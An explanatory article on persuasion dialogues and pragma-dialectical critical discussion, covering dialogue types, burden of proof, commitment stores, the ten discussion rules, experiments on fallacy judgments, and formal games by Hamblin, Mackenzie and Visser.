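# Persuasion Dialogue and Critical Discussion: Rule-Governed Argument as a Way to Find the Truth

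## What a persuasion dialogue is and where the models come from

A persuasion dialogue is a conversation that starts from a difference of opinion and aims to resolve it by argument, with each party trying to persuade the other. Two engineers have a persuasion dialogue when they disagree about whether a bridge will hold and trade reasons until one of them concedes. Philosophers and computer scientists model such conversations as games, whose rules fix which moves a party may make at each point, what each move commits the speaker to, when the dialogue ends and who has won. The study of these games is called formal dialectic. It covers the rules but not how to play well, so a party can follow every rule and still argue badly. *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken, 2006), a survey of the field, treats strategy as a matter for models of the players.

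In their *Editors’ Introduction* to a journal issue on the logician Charles Hamblin, Walton and Johnson (2011) trace the modern models of persuasion dialogue to an idea they associate with Greek democracy, that an intelligent debate over the evidence on both sides is the best way to decide what to accept as true. But by definition, the only goal of a persuasion dialogue is to end a disagreement, which the participants can do without finding the truth.

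### Persuasion among the types of dialogue

Douglas Walton, a Canadian argumentation theorist, introduced the term "persuasion dialogue" in 1984. In *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), Walton and Krabbe sorted dialogues into six main types according to their starting situation, the parties' shared goal and each party's own aim. The table follows the summary of this scheme in *Structuring Dialogue Between the People and Their Representatives*, by Greenwood, Bench-Capon and McBurney.

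| Type | Starting point | Shared goal | Each party's own aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Opposed points of view | To resolve the conflict by talking | To win the other side over |
| Negotiation | Clashing interests, with a need to cooperate | A deal | The best terms for oneself |
| Inquiry | Nobody knows the answer | More knowledge, held in common | To find a proof or destroy one |
| Deliberation | Something has to be done | A decision | To influence the decision |
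| Information seeking | One party lacks knowledge | To spread the knowledge | To get it, pass it on, display it or hide it |
| Quarrel (eristic dialogue) | Antagonism | A new footing for the relationship | To hit the other party and win in front of onlookers |

Real conversations mix these types of dialogue. In *How the Context of Dialogue of an Argument Influences Its Evaluation*, Walton retells a stock example in which two agents deliberate about how to hang a picture, work out that they need a hammer and a nail, and then negotiate over who fetches which. Here the negotiation helps the deliberation, but when pay talks between a union and management turn into a quarrel, the quarrel blocks the negotiation. Persuasion can start inside most of the other types. People seeking information may begin to argue about whether a source is credible, and negotiators may argue about whether an offer is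 in somebody's interest.

For the question of truth the comparison that matters most is with inquiry. According to Krabbe and van Laar (2007), in *About Old and New Dialectic*, the parties to an inquiry may use a premise only if it already belongs to their shared stock of knowledge. A persuader needs much less. Walton spells out rational persuasion in four conditions. Party *a* rationally persuades party *b* to accept a claim *C* when

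1. *b* does not accept *C* to begin with;
2. *a* presents an argument for *C* with premises *P*₁ to *P*ₙ;
3. *b* accepts every one of those premises;
4. the argument is valid by whatever criteria the parties fixed at the opening.

None of the four requires a true premise. If *b* accepts something false, *a* can lead *b* from it to a false conclusion and still meet all four. Walton also notes that a persuader presents only the information that helps its own case, whereas people who deliberate together have to share what they know. Any protection a persuasion dialogue offers against error therefore has to come from the other side's objections.

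### Proponent, opponent and burden of proof

The proponent defends a thesis, the statement that the dialogue is about, and the opponent doubts or denies it. An opponent who only doubts the thesis has made no claim and does not have to argue for anything, but one who holds the opposite view is the proponent of that view and must defend it on request. Prakken explains in *Models of Persuasion Dialogue* that Walton and Krabbe use "dispute" only for this two-sided case.

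Greenwood and colleagues classify conversations about a single proposition by what the two parties believe. If their beliefs are opposed, they disagree or try to persuade; if neither has a view, they inquire; if only one has a view, the other seeks information. The scheme works well for its intended purpose, sorting letters to a government minister, but unlike the formal models, it has no place for a sceptic who has no opinion and still wants to be convinced.

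Burden of proof is the duty to give reasons for a statement when someone challenges it. Walton separates a global burden, which the parties set at the opening and which determines at the close whether a side has succeeded, from a local burden, which attaches to individual moves. In one of Walton and Krabbe's games, a party whose assertion is challenged must give at least one argument for it in the next move. The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford question why the local burden should be a rule. They argue that a party that ignores a challenge runs some risk of failing to persuade, but that this risk is small and lies outside the dialogue. Walton grants that they have a point, but answers that the rule is useful when there is an audience. Listeners will judge a side less favourably if it puts forward a claim and then fails to defend it, and they can compare the two cases better if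 both sides have had to answer. This is a good defence of the rule in a courtroom, but a weaker one when two people are arguing alone.

### Why the models track commitments and not beliefs

A commitment is a statement that publicly binds a party in the dialogue, whether or not the party believes it. The models record each party's commitments, but not their beliefs, in a commitment store that is updated after each move. In Prakken's example, a defendant maintains his innocence in court while knowing that he is guilty. He is committed to his innocence, and the prosecution may hold him to everything that claim implies.

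The practical reason to base the rules on what people have said, rather than what they privately believe, is that the parties can check it. Walton (1993), in *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies*, uses the trick question about whether you have stopped cheating on your taxes. The question is fair if the respondent has already admitted to cheating. Otherwise, she may object that the questioner should first ask whether she ever cheated. The parties can tell which case applies by looking at what she said earlier, without guessing what either of them thinks.

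Hamblin had philosophical motives as well. In *What Hamblin's Book Fallacies Was About*, Mackenzie (2011), a former member of Hamblin's seminar in Sydney, places him between Karl Popper, who supervised Hamblin's doctorate, and the later Wittgenstein. Both distrusted explanations that rest on belief, and Hamblin preferred to speak of what people accept. He applied the same idea to judging arguments. According to course notes on his book from McMaster University, he compared three standards for a premise: that it be true, that somebody know it to be true, or only that the parties accept it. Hamblin thought that in practice an argument is good if its premises and its kind of inference are accepted, even if a premise is false. In a comment preserved in the notes, a student found this too weak and wanted premises that it would be rational to accept, which seems a fair complaint if the exchange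 is meant to find the truth.

Another objection comes from Godden (2010), who argues in *The importance of belief in argumentation* that a change of commitment does not by itself resolve a difference of opinion. The new commitment has to last beyond the discussion and guide what the person does afterwards, and he thinks this happens only when the person's beliefs have changed. If he is right, a referee still needs a public record of commitments, but cannot conclude that two people no longer disagree just because one of them has withdrawn her claim.

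### Six moves and a short dialogue

The models differ in their details but draw on much the same moves. In Prakken's terms there are six:

- *claim*: the speaker asserts that something is so;
- *why*: the speaker challenges a statement and asks for reasons;
- *since*: the speaker gives reasons for a statement;
- *concede*: the speaker admits a statement;
- *retract*: the speaker gives up a statement, or declares that he has no commitment to it;
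- *question*: the speaker asks whether another party takes a statement to be so.

Prakken illustrates them with a dialogue about a car. Paul's moves carry a P and Olga's an O.

| Move | What the speaker does | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Paul claims that his car is safe. | claim |
| O2 | Olga asks for his grounds. | why |
| P3 | Paul points out that the car has an airbag. | since |
| O4 | Olga grants the airbag. | concede |
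| O5 | She claims that the car is not safe all the same. | claim |
| P6 | Paul asks for her grounds. | why |
| O7 | Olga cites newspaper reports of airbags that went off for no reason. | since |
| P8 | Paul grants that the newspapers reported this. | concede |
| P9 | He adds that it proves nothing, since newspapers are unreliable on technical matters. | since |
| O10 | Olga gives a different reason why the car is not safe: its top speed is very high. | since |
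| P11 | Paul withdraws his claim that the car is safe. | retract |

At O2 Olga only doubts that the car is safe. If Paul had replied by asking why it should *not* be safe, he would have demanded reasons from someone who had claimed nothing. At O5 she claims the opposite, which turns the exchange into a dispute, so Paul may ask for her reasons at P6. A party normally answers a *why* by giving reasons or retracting the claim. The other party can respond to a *claim* by challenging it, making a counterclaim or conceding.

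The sixth move, *question*, does not occur. Olga could have used it before O10 by asking Paul whether he thinks very fast cars are dangerous. He might then have said yes, said no, or declined to take a stand. She would have been asking for his position, rather than for his grounds as she would with *why*.

Olga and Paul also attack each other's arguments in different ways. Olga argues for the opposite conclusion, that the car is not safe, which the philosopher John Pollock called rebutting. At P9 Paul instead denies that her evidence supports her conclusion, which Pollock called undercutting. Olga never answers P9 and moves from the newspapers to the car's speed, as the rules of many models allow. Paul's argument from the airbag also depends on an assumption he doesn't state, that cars with airbags are usually safe.

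Paul gives in at P11, but he could have kept arguing. In a variant by Walton, he answers the point about speed by citing a consumer magazine, this time a reliable source, that rates this type of car as safe. When Olga persists, he adds that quick acceleration can help a driver get out of trouble. The car is the same in both versions, but Paul thinks of more replies in the variant.

### Where the models come from

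Exchanges with fixed roles are much older than the models. Krabbe and van Laar reconstruct from Aristotle a practice in Plato's Academy in which an Answerer chose one of two contradictory statements as his thesis. A Questioner, in the manner of Socrates, tried to refute him by getting him to admit premises from which the other statement followed. In the obligation games of medieval logicians, a respondent agreed to uphold a statement and had to keep later answers consistent with it. The modern line starts with the German logician Paul Lorenzen, whose 1958 paper comes first among the landmark works listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic*. Lorenzen and Kuno Lorenz explained logic through a game between a proponent and an opponent, whose rules are described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic*. A player who asserts "A and B" must defend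 whichever half the other player picks, but can choose which half to defend after asserting "A or B". A formula is valid if the proponent has a winning strategy, meaning a way to win whatever the opponent does. Winning a single dialogue does not show that a formula is valid. For example, the proponent can win a dialogue over the invalid formula "*a*, and if *a* then *a*" if the opponent picks the second half, but loses if the opponent picks the first.

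Hamblin's *Fallacies* (1970) gave the field its name and its commitment stores. Its games include a version of the medieval game and a "Why-Because" system, though Hamblin said the purpose of his main game was to exchange information and gave it no explicit rules for winning. Else Barth and Krabbe (1982) connected Lorenzen's logic with the study of everyday argument. In Amsterdam, Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst (1984) proposed the critical discussion, an ideal model with four stages and a code of rules, which Walton counts as a kind of persuasion dialogue. Walton and Krabbe (1995) then combined the strict Lorenzen tradition with the looser Hamblin one. By then computer scientists were interested too. Researchers in AI and law wanted to model fair procedure as well as valid inference, designers of tutoring software wanted to teach students to argue, and people building systems of several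 programs needed protocols for how the programs interact.

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed that two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question before a human judge, who picks the winner. The debaters have to convince the judge rather than each other, and Walton had used that difference in 1993 to distinguish a debate from a critical discussion.

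## Critical discussion: its four stages and its rules

Van Eemeren and Grootendorst began studying argument together in the early 1970s. They called their theory "pragma-dialectics" because they treated every contribution to an argument as a speech act, something a person does by speaking, and because these acts belong to a regulated exchange between two parties. The theory's central model, the critical discussion, describes how an exchange would go if both parties wanted only to resolve their difference on the merits. In *Argumentation Theory and Argumentative Practices*, van Eemeren (2017) stresses that the model is an ideal and not a description of how people argue. He and Grootendorst thought intellectual and social progress needed a constant flow of differing opinions, and they wanted people to get sensibly from one difference to the next, not to stop disagreeing.

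Their "protagonist", "antagonist" and "standpoint" are the proponent, opponent and thesis of the other models.

### The four stages

| Stage | What the parties do | Typical speech acts | What they must settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confrontation | One party puts forward a thesis and the other doubts or denies it | Asserting the thesis; declining to accept it | What they disagree about |
| Opening | They take on roles and look for common ground | Challenging the other to defend the thesis; accepting the challenge; agreeing on premises and rules | Who defends what, from which premises, and what counts as success |
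| Argumentation | The proponent gives reasons and the opponent tests them | Asserting reasons; accepting or rejecting them; asking for more | Whether the reasons hold up |
| Concluding | They establish the result | Maintaining or withdrawing the thesis; accepting or rejecting it | Whether the difference is resolved, and in whose favour |

At any stage a party may also ask what the other means, and the other then has to explain.

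*A dialogue game for critical discussion* (Visser, 2016) uses a small dispute about going out for dinner as an example. The version below adds names and fills in the early stages.

In the confrontation stage, Ruth says that she and Tom should go out for dinner, and Tom doubts it. Pragma-dialecticians call this difference "non-mixed" because Tom has no plan of his own. If he had said that they should stay at home, it would have been "mixed".

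*Opening.* Tom asks Ruth to make her case and she agrees. They find they agree that the fridge is empty, that it is Friday, and that they have no other plans. They also agree to look up any fact they dispute, such as whether a restaurant is open. Ruth needs this common ground to defend her thesis, so if Tom refused to accept any shared premises or rules, she would no longer have a duty to defend it against him.

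*Argumentation.* Ruth points out that the fridge is empty. Tom grants this but doesn't see why they can't go shopping. She adds that going out wouldn't be unusual for them. Tom doubts this, so they start a sub-discussion in which Ruth defends it as a smaller thesis. She says it's Friday, but Tom doesn't think this is enough. She adds that they have no other plans, and he accepts that dinner out is not unusual on a free Friday. He then accepts this as a reason for going out tonight.

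*Conclusion.* Ruth maintains her thesis, Tom gives up his doubt, and they go to a restaurant.

Tom could have challenged her further, since an evening out can be usual and still be a bad idea, but he broke no rule. *Correspondence between the pragma-dialectical discussion model and the argument interchange format* (Visser, Bex and colleagues, 2011) explains that an opponent may keep criticising throughout the discussion but has no duty to try every possible attack, and may accept the first argument offered. How severely a critical discussion tests a thesis therefore depends a great deal on the opponent.

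### The ten rules

*A Systematic Theory of Argumentation* (van Eemeren and Grootendorst, 2004) gives a technical procedure of fifteen rules and a practical code of ten for people who want to argue reasonably. The table paraphrases the most recent wording of the ten, from *The Pragma-Dialectical Approach to the Fallacies Revisited* (van Eemeren and Garssen, 2023). The breaches are invented and continue the dispute about dinner.

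| Rule | In plain words | A move that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Freedom | Neither party may stop the other from putting forward a thesis or doubting one. | Ruth tells Tom that if he keeps asking questions he can cook for himself all month. |
| 2. Obligation to defend | Whoever puts forward a thesis must defend it on request. | "Take it from me, we need to go out." |
| 3. Standpoint | An attack must address the thesis that the other party really put forward. | Tom argues against eating out every night, which Ruth never proposed. |
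| 4. Relevance | A party may defend a thesis only with arguments, and only with arguments that bear on it. | Ruth answers Tom's doubts by praising her own good judgement. |
| 5. Unexpressed premise | A party may not invent unstated premises for the other side or disown its own. | Ruth argues from the empty fridge, then denies having assumed that they can't shop first. |
| 6. Starting point | A party may not pass something off as agreed when it isn't, or deny what both agreed. | Tom, having accepted that the fridge is empty, now denies it. |
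| 7. Validity | Reasoning that a party spells out in full must be logically valid. | "If we had work tomorrow, we should stay in. We don't, so we should go out." |
| 8. Argument scheme | Other reasoning must use a suitable type of argument and apply it correctly. | Ruth cites her dentist as an authority on how to spend a Friday evening. |
| 9. Concluding | After a failed defence the proponent must give up the thesis; after a conclusive one the opponent must give up the doubt. | Ruth runs out of arguments and insists that they should go out all the same. |
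| 10. Language use | Neither party may speak unclearly or ambiguously, or misread the other on purpose. | Ruth gets Tom to agree to "a bite to eat" and then books a five-course dinner. |

### What the concluding rule requires

Once the arguing is over, Rule 9 requires a proponent whose defence has failed to give up her thesis, and an opponent who has lost to give up her doubts.

The fifteen technical rules let the parties tell whether a defence has succeeded. The opponent can attack an argument's premise or the support that the premise gives to the thesis. If he attacks the premise, both parties check whether it is among the starting points they agreed on. If it isn't, they can check it by whatever method they chose in the opening stage, such as consulting an encyclopaedia, or hold a sub-discussion about it. If he attacks the support, the check depends on the kind of reasoning. They test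 fully stated deductive reasoning against the logic they agreed to use. For other reasoning, they identify the type of argument, ask whether they both allow it, and go through its critical questions. With an appeal to authority, for example, they would ask whether the person is an expert in the right field. The defence is conclusive if both the premise and the support hold up. The attack is conclusive if one or the other has failed in every argument for the thesis.

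Nobody referees the discussion, so the duty to give way rests on what the parties agreed in the opening stage. If they cannot agree on whether the defence succeeded, the technical rules allow them to stop with both positions unchanged, but their difference stays unresolved. A judge's verdict does not count as a resolution either, because it can settle a dispute without changing either party's mind.

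The duty is also limited. If Ruth fails, she must drop the claim that they should go out, but Tom has not shown that they should stay in. He would need another discussion for that, as Visser and colleagues note. If Ruth succeeds, she never has to defend the same thesis to Tom again on the same premises and under the same rules, but she may have to defend it to someone else. If she declares her thesis true merely because she defended it successfully, she commits a fallacy that van Eemeren and Garssen list as a breach of rule 9, "making an absolute of the success of the defence". So even within the theory, a successful defence does not prove the thesis true. Critics go further and object that the whole model aims at agreement rather than truth.

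### Fallacies as breaches of the rules

In the older approach that Hamblin criticised in 1970, a fallacy was an argument that looks valid but isn't. This definition fits some traditional fallacies badly, such as threats, which are hardly arguments at all. Pragma-dialecticians instead call a move a fallacy if it breaks any of the rules, whichever party makes it and at whatever stage, because a breach hinders the parties from resolving their difference on the merits. Logical validity is then only one standard among several, and it applies only to reasoning that a party has spelled out in full. A personal attack breaks the freedom rule because, as *The Conventional Validity Of The Pragma-Dialectical Freedom Rule* (2002) puts it, it is a way to eliminate the other person as a serious partner in the discussion. Oregon State University's open textbook *Ten Rules for Ethical Arguments* gives the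 example of "Bush is stupid", an attack that let people avoid talking about policy.

This definition regroups the fallacies. Logic books use a single Latin name, *argumentum ad verecundiam*, for misuse of authority, but van Eemeren and Garssen distinguish three offences under it. Someone who says "you can take it from me" evades the duty to defend a claim (rule 2). Someone who defends a claim only by parading her own qualities breaks the relevance rule (rule 4). Someone who cites an expert from the wrong field misapplies an otherwise acceptable type of argument (rule 8). The appeal to popularity splits in a similar way, and one of its variants is the same kind of mistake as citing the wrong expert. The rules also identify moves that had no name before, such as declaring a thesis sacrosanct or wording it so that it is immune to criticism.

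The stages and rules are meant for people who are trying to resolve a difference of opinion on the merits. Before an analyst can call a move fallacious, she has to decide how far the conversation can be read as a critical discussion. For many real conversations, that is harder than judging the move itself.

### Do the rules work, and do people accept them?

Van Eemeren and Grootendorst set two tests for their rules. The rules have *problem validity* if they make it possible to resolve differences of opinion, and *conventional validity* if the parties find them acceptable. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst put problem validity first, because the parties' acceptance of the rules matters little if the rules can't help resolve their disagreement.

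They argue for problem validity rule by rule. If people cannot voice their doubts, the difference never comes into the open; if the proponent will not defend her thesis, there is nothing to test; if the parties misstate each other's views, they may settle a difference they never had. According to van Eemeren, the litmus test for any such theory is whether it can separate fallacies from sound moves, and he reports that the rules exclude every type on the traditional list. This is good evidence that the rules cover the known ways of derailing a discussion, but weaker evidence that people who follow them will resolve their differences. The authors also knew the traditional list when they wrote the rules. According to *The Conventional Validity of Pragma-Dialectical Theory*, they hold that empirical data can neither confirm nor refute the problem validity of a normative theory.

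Conventional validity depends on people's judgments, and van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels (2009), in *Conventional Validity of the Pragma-Dialectical Discussion Rules*, tried to test it with data. Their project ran from 1996 to 2008 and studied ordinary arguers. *The (Un)Reasonableness Of Ad Hominem Fallacies* (1998), an early report on the project, defines these as people with no special knowledge of argumentation theory or training in it. The researchers did not ask participants about the rules, which might have seemed too abstract. Instead, participants read short dialogues between two speakers, set at home, in politics or in science, and rated how reasonable one contribution was on a scale from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable), with 4 as neutral. Some contributions were fallacies. Others looked similar but broke no rule, such as a personal attack that was fair in the circumstances.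 Each questionnaire included several clear-cut examples of each fallacy and avoided loaded topics. The researchers repeated a number of the studies with participants from the Netherlands, the UK, Germany, Spain and Indonesia.

The table gives a selection of the average ratings that van Eemeren and Garssen report.

| Fallacious move | Rule broken | Fallacy | Sound counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct threat | Freedom | 1.86 | 5.41 |
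| Insulting the other party | Freedom | 2.91 | 5.29 |
| Casting suspicion on the other party's motives | Freedom | 3.89 | 5.29 |
| "You do it yourself" (*tu quoque*) | Freedom | 4.45 | 5.29 |
| Shifting the burden of proof | Obligation to defend | 2.37 | 4.51 |
| Appeal to popularity | Argument scheme | 2.77 | 5.88 |
| Slippery slope | Argument scheme | 3.31 | 5.31 |
| "It must be true, because it would be bad if it weren't" | Argument scheme | 3.92 | 4.39 |
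| "It must be true, because nobody has proved the opposite" | Concluding | 2.56 | 5.56 |

The team tested 24 kinds of fallacy, and participants rated 23 of them below the neutral point for reasonableness. The exception was *tu quoque*, in which a speaker dismisses an opponent for not living up to his own words. Participants rated it slightly above neutral, but still less reasonable than its sound counterpart. Van Eemeren and Garssen regard the results as strong support for the conventional validity of the rules.

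For the fallacies in the study, that seems right. But those fallacies came from only four of the ten rules: freedom, obligation to defend, argument scheme and concluding. The only fallacy under the concluding rule (rule 9) was treating a claim as true because nobody had proved the opposite. Participants did not judge a proponent who keeps her thesis after her defence has failed, or an opponent who goes on doubting after a conclusive defence. Both violate the central duties of rule 9, so we can't tell from the experiments whether ordinary people recognise those duties. The ratings also show what people think of a move, which is not quite the same as accepting the rule behind it. Someone might rate a threat poorly because it is nasty and have no view about whether it makes a disagreement harder to resolve.

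### Arguing to win within the rules

Fallacies often succeed even though people are good at recognising them, partly because real arguers, unlike those in the ideal model, also want to win. In the late 1990s van Eemeren and Peter Houtlosser added this aim to the theory as *strategic manoeuvring*, the attempt to be both effective and reasonable in every move. Parties can manoeuvre at each stage. They can define the disagreement in the way that suits them best, press for convenient starting points, pick the arguments most likely to persuade this opponent, and steer towards the most favourable reading of the result. Such manoeuvring is not wrong in itself, and it "derails" into a fallacy only when a party breaks a rule in order to win.

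Sound and fallacious versions of the same manoeuvre can look alike, and arguers exploit this. In two experiments, van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels disguised insults as criticism of someone posing as an authority, whose credentials it is fair to attack. Participants judged the disguised insults substantially less unreasonable than plain ones. They were also more lenient towards threats that could pass as friendly advice. A further experiment used arguments that infer whether something is true from whether its consequences are good or bad. Participants judged these less unreasonable when wording such as "should be seen as" blurred the difference between what is true and what is desirable. With the earlier ratings, these results suggest that people share many of the standards but do not reliably notice violations. The earlier studies used only clear-cut cases, so their averages probably overstate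 how well people would do in a real argument.

Strategic manoeuvring also brings the critical discussion closer to Walton's persuasion dialogue, where each party wants to win. For Walton, however, each type of dialogue has its own standards, so a threat that would ruin a persuasion dialogue may be a normal move in a negotiation. Pragma-dialecticians apply their model much more widely. According to *Reasonableness in context* (2014), the rules express general and perhaps universal norms for sound argument, which do not belong to any one type of activity. How to apply them depends on the setting. In a criminal trial, for example, it is proper to ask whether a witness is reliable, but van Eemeren and Garssen think the same question would be out of place in an academic debate.

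The two models also differ in whether the loser must give way. In a critical discussion, an opponent who faces a conclusive defence has to give up his doubt. Walton's four conditions for rational persuasion test whether one party has persuaded the other, and they include no such duty.

### From a model to a playable game

Until recently, the rules of the critical discussion were not precise enough for a computer to be programmed to follow them. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst wrote them in ordinary language, without specifying exactly which moves are available or which may follow which. Erik Krabbe had formalised the argumentation stage but left out the speech acts. Visser wanted to stay closer to the original and built three games of increasing complexity, as groundwork for software to help analysts of argument.

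His simplest game covers only the argumentation stage and takes the results of the earlier stages as given. The proponent defends one thesis, *T*, which the opponent doubts without claiming the opposite. The players share a non-empty set of agreed starting points, *SP*, and use propositional logic to check inferences. At the start the proponent is committed to *SP* and *T*, and the opponent only to *SP*. The proponent opens with an argument *A*, which commits him to *A* and to "*A*, therefore *T*". The opponent can accept the argument, which adds the same two commitments to her own, or doubt either of them. The proponent can respond to a doubt by calling for a joint check or by withdrawing the argument. Players take turns, make one move at a time and may not repeat a move, so the game has to end. The proponent wins if the opponent accepts the argument and loses if he withdraws it.

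In Visser's example the thesis is "I will be late", and both players have already accepted that the train is delayed.

| Turn | Player | Move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proponent | Argues that the train is delayed |
| 2 | Opponent | Doubts that the train is delayed |
| 3 | Proponent | Calls for a check against the starting points, which confirms the delay |
| 4 | Opponent | Doubts that he will be late because the train is delayed |
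| 5 | Proponent | Withdraws the argument and loses |

The proponent loses, even though most people would think he had a good argument, because "the train is delayed" does not entail "I will be late" in propositional logic. Visser uses this logic until somebody adds a subtler account of everyday reasoning. In *A Formal Perspective On The Pragma-Dialectical Discussion Model* (2014), Visser grants that this first game has little value as something to play and is meant as a base for fuller versions.

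The second game adds the concluding stage and ties each move to a speech act. While writing it, Visser found an apparent conflict in the original rules. Going from the argumentation stage to the concluding stage can require one party to make two moves in a row, which the technical rules forbid. He avoided the problem by making the withdrawal of an argument a separate move, which has no direct counterpart among the model's speech acts. He also added a move for asking the other player to act on the result of a check. In the third game, the proponent can answer criticism with further arguments, as in the dispute about dinner. The opponent cannot defend a rival thesis in any of the three games. The players also begin each game with their disagreement defined and their premises agreed, though getting that far may take most of the effort in a real discussion.

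Visser also had to change how the game records commitments. When the proponent withdraws his argument at turn 5, the first game deletes both the inference and "the train is delayed" from his commitments. Both players accepted that statement at the outset, but now only the opponent is committed to it. To prevent such mismatches, Visser's second game lets the proponent withdraw either a premise or the inference and keep the other.

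## How commitments are recorded

Visser's trouble with the premise that one player lost and the other kept was a problem of recording commitments, and every formal model of dialogue has to solve such problems. Prakken treats the commitment store of a party *a* as a function *C*ₐ that maps any finite dialogue *d* to the set of statements *a* is committed to at the end of it. *C*ₐ(∅) is the set of commitments *a* starts with, and *C*ₐ(*d*, *m*) is *a*'s store after the move *m* follows *d*.

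The new store must depend only on the old store and the latest move: if *C*ₐ(*d*) = *C*ₐ(*d*′), then *C*ₐ(*d*, *m*) = *C*ₐ(*d*′, *m*). A referee who has the current stores can therefore update them without a transcript. Prakken also requires that nobody start with commitments that conflict with their own side, so an opponent's store cannot contain the thesis at the outset.

Most systems share the update rules below, where *s* is the speaker, φ is any statement and *S* is a set of reasons.

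| Move | New store of the speaker | In words |
|---|---|---|
| *claim* φ | *C*ₛ(*d*, *m*) = *C*ₛ(*d*) ∪ {φ} | Add φ |
| *why* φ | *C*ₛ(*d*, *m*) = *C*ₛ(*d*) | Change nothing |
| *concede* φ | *C*ₛ(*d*, *m*) = *C*ₛ(*d*) ∪ {φ} | Add φ |
| *retract* φ | *C*ₛ(*d*, *m*) = *C*ₛ(*d*) − {φ} | Remove φ |
| φ *since* *S* | *C*ₛ(*d*, *m*) ⊇ *C*ₛ(*d*) ∪ *S* | Add at least the reasons in *S* |

The rule for *since* uses ⊇ ("contains at least"), while the other rules use an equals sign, because systems disagree about what else an argument commits the speaker to. Some add the conclusion φ, and others add the link from the reasons to the conclusion, "if *S*, then φ".

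Applied to Paul and Olga's dialogue about the car, the rules give these changes:

| Move | Paul's store | Olga's store |
|---|---|---|
| P1 (*claim*) | + the car is safe | |
| O2 (*why*) | | |
| P3 (*since*) | + it has an airbag | |
| O4 (*concede*) | | + it has an airbag |
| O5 (*claim*) | | + the car is not safe |
| P6 (*why*) | | |
| O7 (*since*) | | + newspapers reported faulty airbags |
| P8 (*concede*) | + newspapers reported faulty airbags | |
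| P9 (*since*) | + newspapers are unreliable on technical matters | |
| O10 (*since*) | | + its top speed is very high |
| P11 (*retract*) | − the car is safe | |

At the end, both are committed to the claims that the car has an airbag and that newspapers published the reports. Only Olga is committed to the claim that the car is unsafe, because Paul withdrew his own claim without accepting hers. He also hasn't accepted her claim about the top speed, although she made it just before he gave in. The record doesn't show why he changed his mind.

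The choice about *since* also matters when Paul withdraws a claim. If P3 also commits him to "if it has an airbag, it is safe", then after P11 he still holds two statements that together imply the claim he has just withdrawn. Some systems would not let him keep both statements without the claim.

### Hamblin's Why-Because system

Under these rules, a move changes only the speaker's own store. In Hamblin's main system, the Why-Because system with questions, a speaker can also add statements to the other party's store. The players, White and Black, take turns, starting with White, and use the language of propositional logic. The table follows Kacprzak and Yaskorska's (2014) account of the system in *Dialogue Protocols for Formal Fallacies*.

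| Move | Effect on the stores | Permitted replies |
|---|---|---|
| Statement *A* | Adds *A* to the speaker's store, and to the hearer's unless the hearer at once denies *A* or disclaims it | No set reply |
| No commitment *A* | Removes *A* from the speaker's store | No set reply |
| Question *A*, *B* | Adds "*A* or *B*" to both stores, unless the hearer rejects it | *A*; *B*; neither; no commitment |
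| Why *A*? | Adds *A* to the hearer's store, unless the hearer denies or disclaims it | See below |
| Resolve *A* | None | No commitment *A*; no commitment not-*A* |

Hamblin thought that rules like these give each kind of move its meaning. Van Laar explains that a question of the form "*P* or *Q*?" is simply a move that must be followed by one of those four replies. Similarly, Mackenzie reports that for Hamblin the main theoretical purpose of the stores was to define a statement as a move that affects them in a certain way.

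A player who hears "Why *A*?" can

- deny *A*;
- declare that he has no commitment to *A*;
- put *A* in other words that are equivalent to it by definition;
- give a reason, by stating both *B* and "if *B*, then *A*".

The basic rules let White ask "Why *A*?" even if Black has never said *A*, so Black needs the option of denying it. Kacprzak and Yaskorska have him deny *A*, whereas Walton (2011), in *Burden of Proof in a Modified Hamblin Dialogue System*, has him assert it. Denial makes better sense, since repeating *A* would give White nothing new.

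Hamblin considered two extra rules to prevent begging the question. The first allows a player to ask "Why *A*?" only if the hearer is committed to *A* and the questioner is not. The second requires both players to be committed already to any reasons given in the answer. Together they stop a player from supporting *p* with *q* and then *q* with *p*, because the questioner has not accepted *p*. But the second rule would also have stopped Paul from mentioning his airbag at P3, since Olga had not yet agreed that the car had one. Hamblin called it "unnecessarily strong".

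Walton tests the system on a quarrel about a garden rake. Alfred says that Bob stole it from Kathy. When Dana asks why she should believe that, Alfred says that Bob took it from Kathy's yard, and when she asks for support, he says that Mary saw Bob do it. Dana replies that Mary has lied in the past. Alfred ignores this and asks Dana to prove that Bob did *not* steal the rake, which hurts his case, because Dana says that Bob has a bill of sale. The basic rules prescribe replies only to questions, challenges and demands to resolve, so they don't oblige Alfred to respond to a statement like the one about Mary, though many people would call his question an improper attempt to shift the burden of proof. Hamblin did not use a full notion of burden of proof, and spoke more loosely of which player has the "initiative".

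The "resolve" demand is for a player who has committed himself to both a statement and its negation. He must say which of the two he gives up. Hamblin wanted to model Socratic questioning, and Pavlova (2017), in *What Hamblin's Formal Dialectic Tells About the Medieval Logical Disputation*, works through a case taken from the philosopher Boethius. It concerns three statements:

- *p*: the things that exist tend toward the good;
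- *q*: the things that exist are good in themselves;
- *r*: everything tends toward what is like it.

White asks all the questions.

| Round | White | Black | Change in Black's store |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks about *p* | Accepts it | + *p* |
| 2 | Asks about *q* | Denies it | + not-*q* |
| 3 | Asks about *r* | Accepts it | + *r* |
| 4 | Asks whether not-*q* and *r* together imply not-*p* | Accepts that they do | + "if not-*q* and *r*, then not-*p*" |
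| 5 | Asks whether *p* or not-*p* | Answers not-*p* | + not-*p* |
| 6 | Demands that Black resolve *p* and not-*p* | Gives up *p* | − *p* |

Black's position is already contradictory after round 4, since his answers imply not-*p* while he still holds *p*. White needs one more question to make the contradiction explicit. In round 6 Black could have kept *p* and given up not-*p*, but his other answers would still have implied not-*p*, and White could have asked about it again. Pavlova notes that Hamblin doesn't specify what should happen to statements related to the one a player gives up.

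### Mackenzie's record of challenges

Jim Mackenzie developed Hamblin's approach in *Question-begging in non-cumulative systems* (1979). In a "non-cumulative" system, commitment stores can shrink as well as grow. Many later writers say they build on Mackenzie's system, though according to Prakken most borrow only some of its moves. Both players may claim, question, challenge, retract and demand a resolution. The system has no separate move for giving an argument, so a player argues by answering a challenge with another claim.

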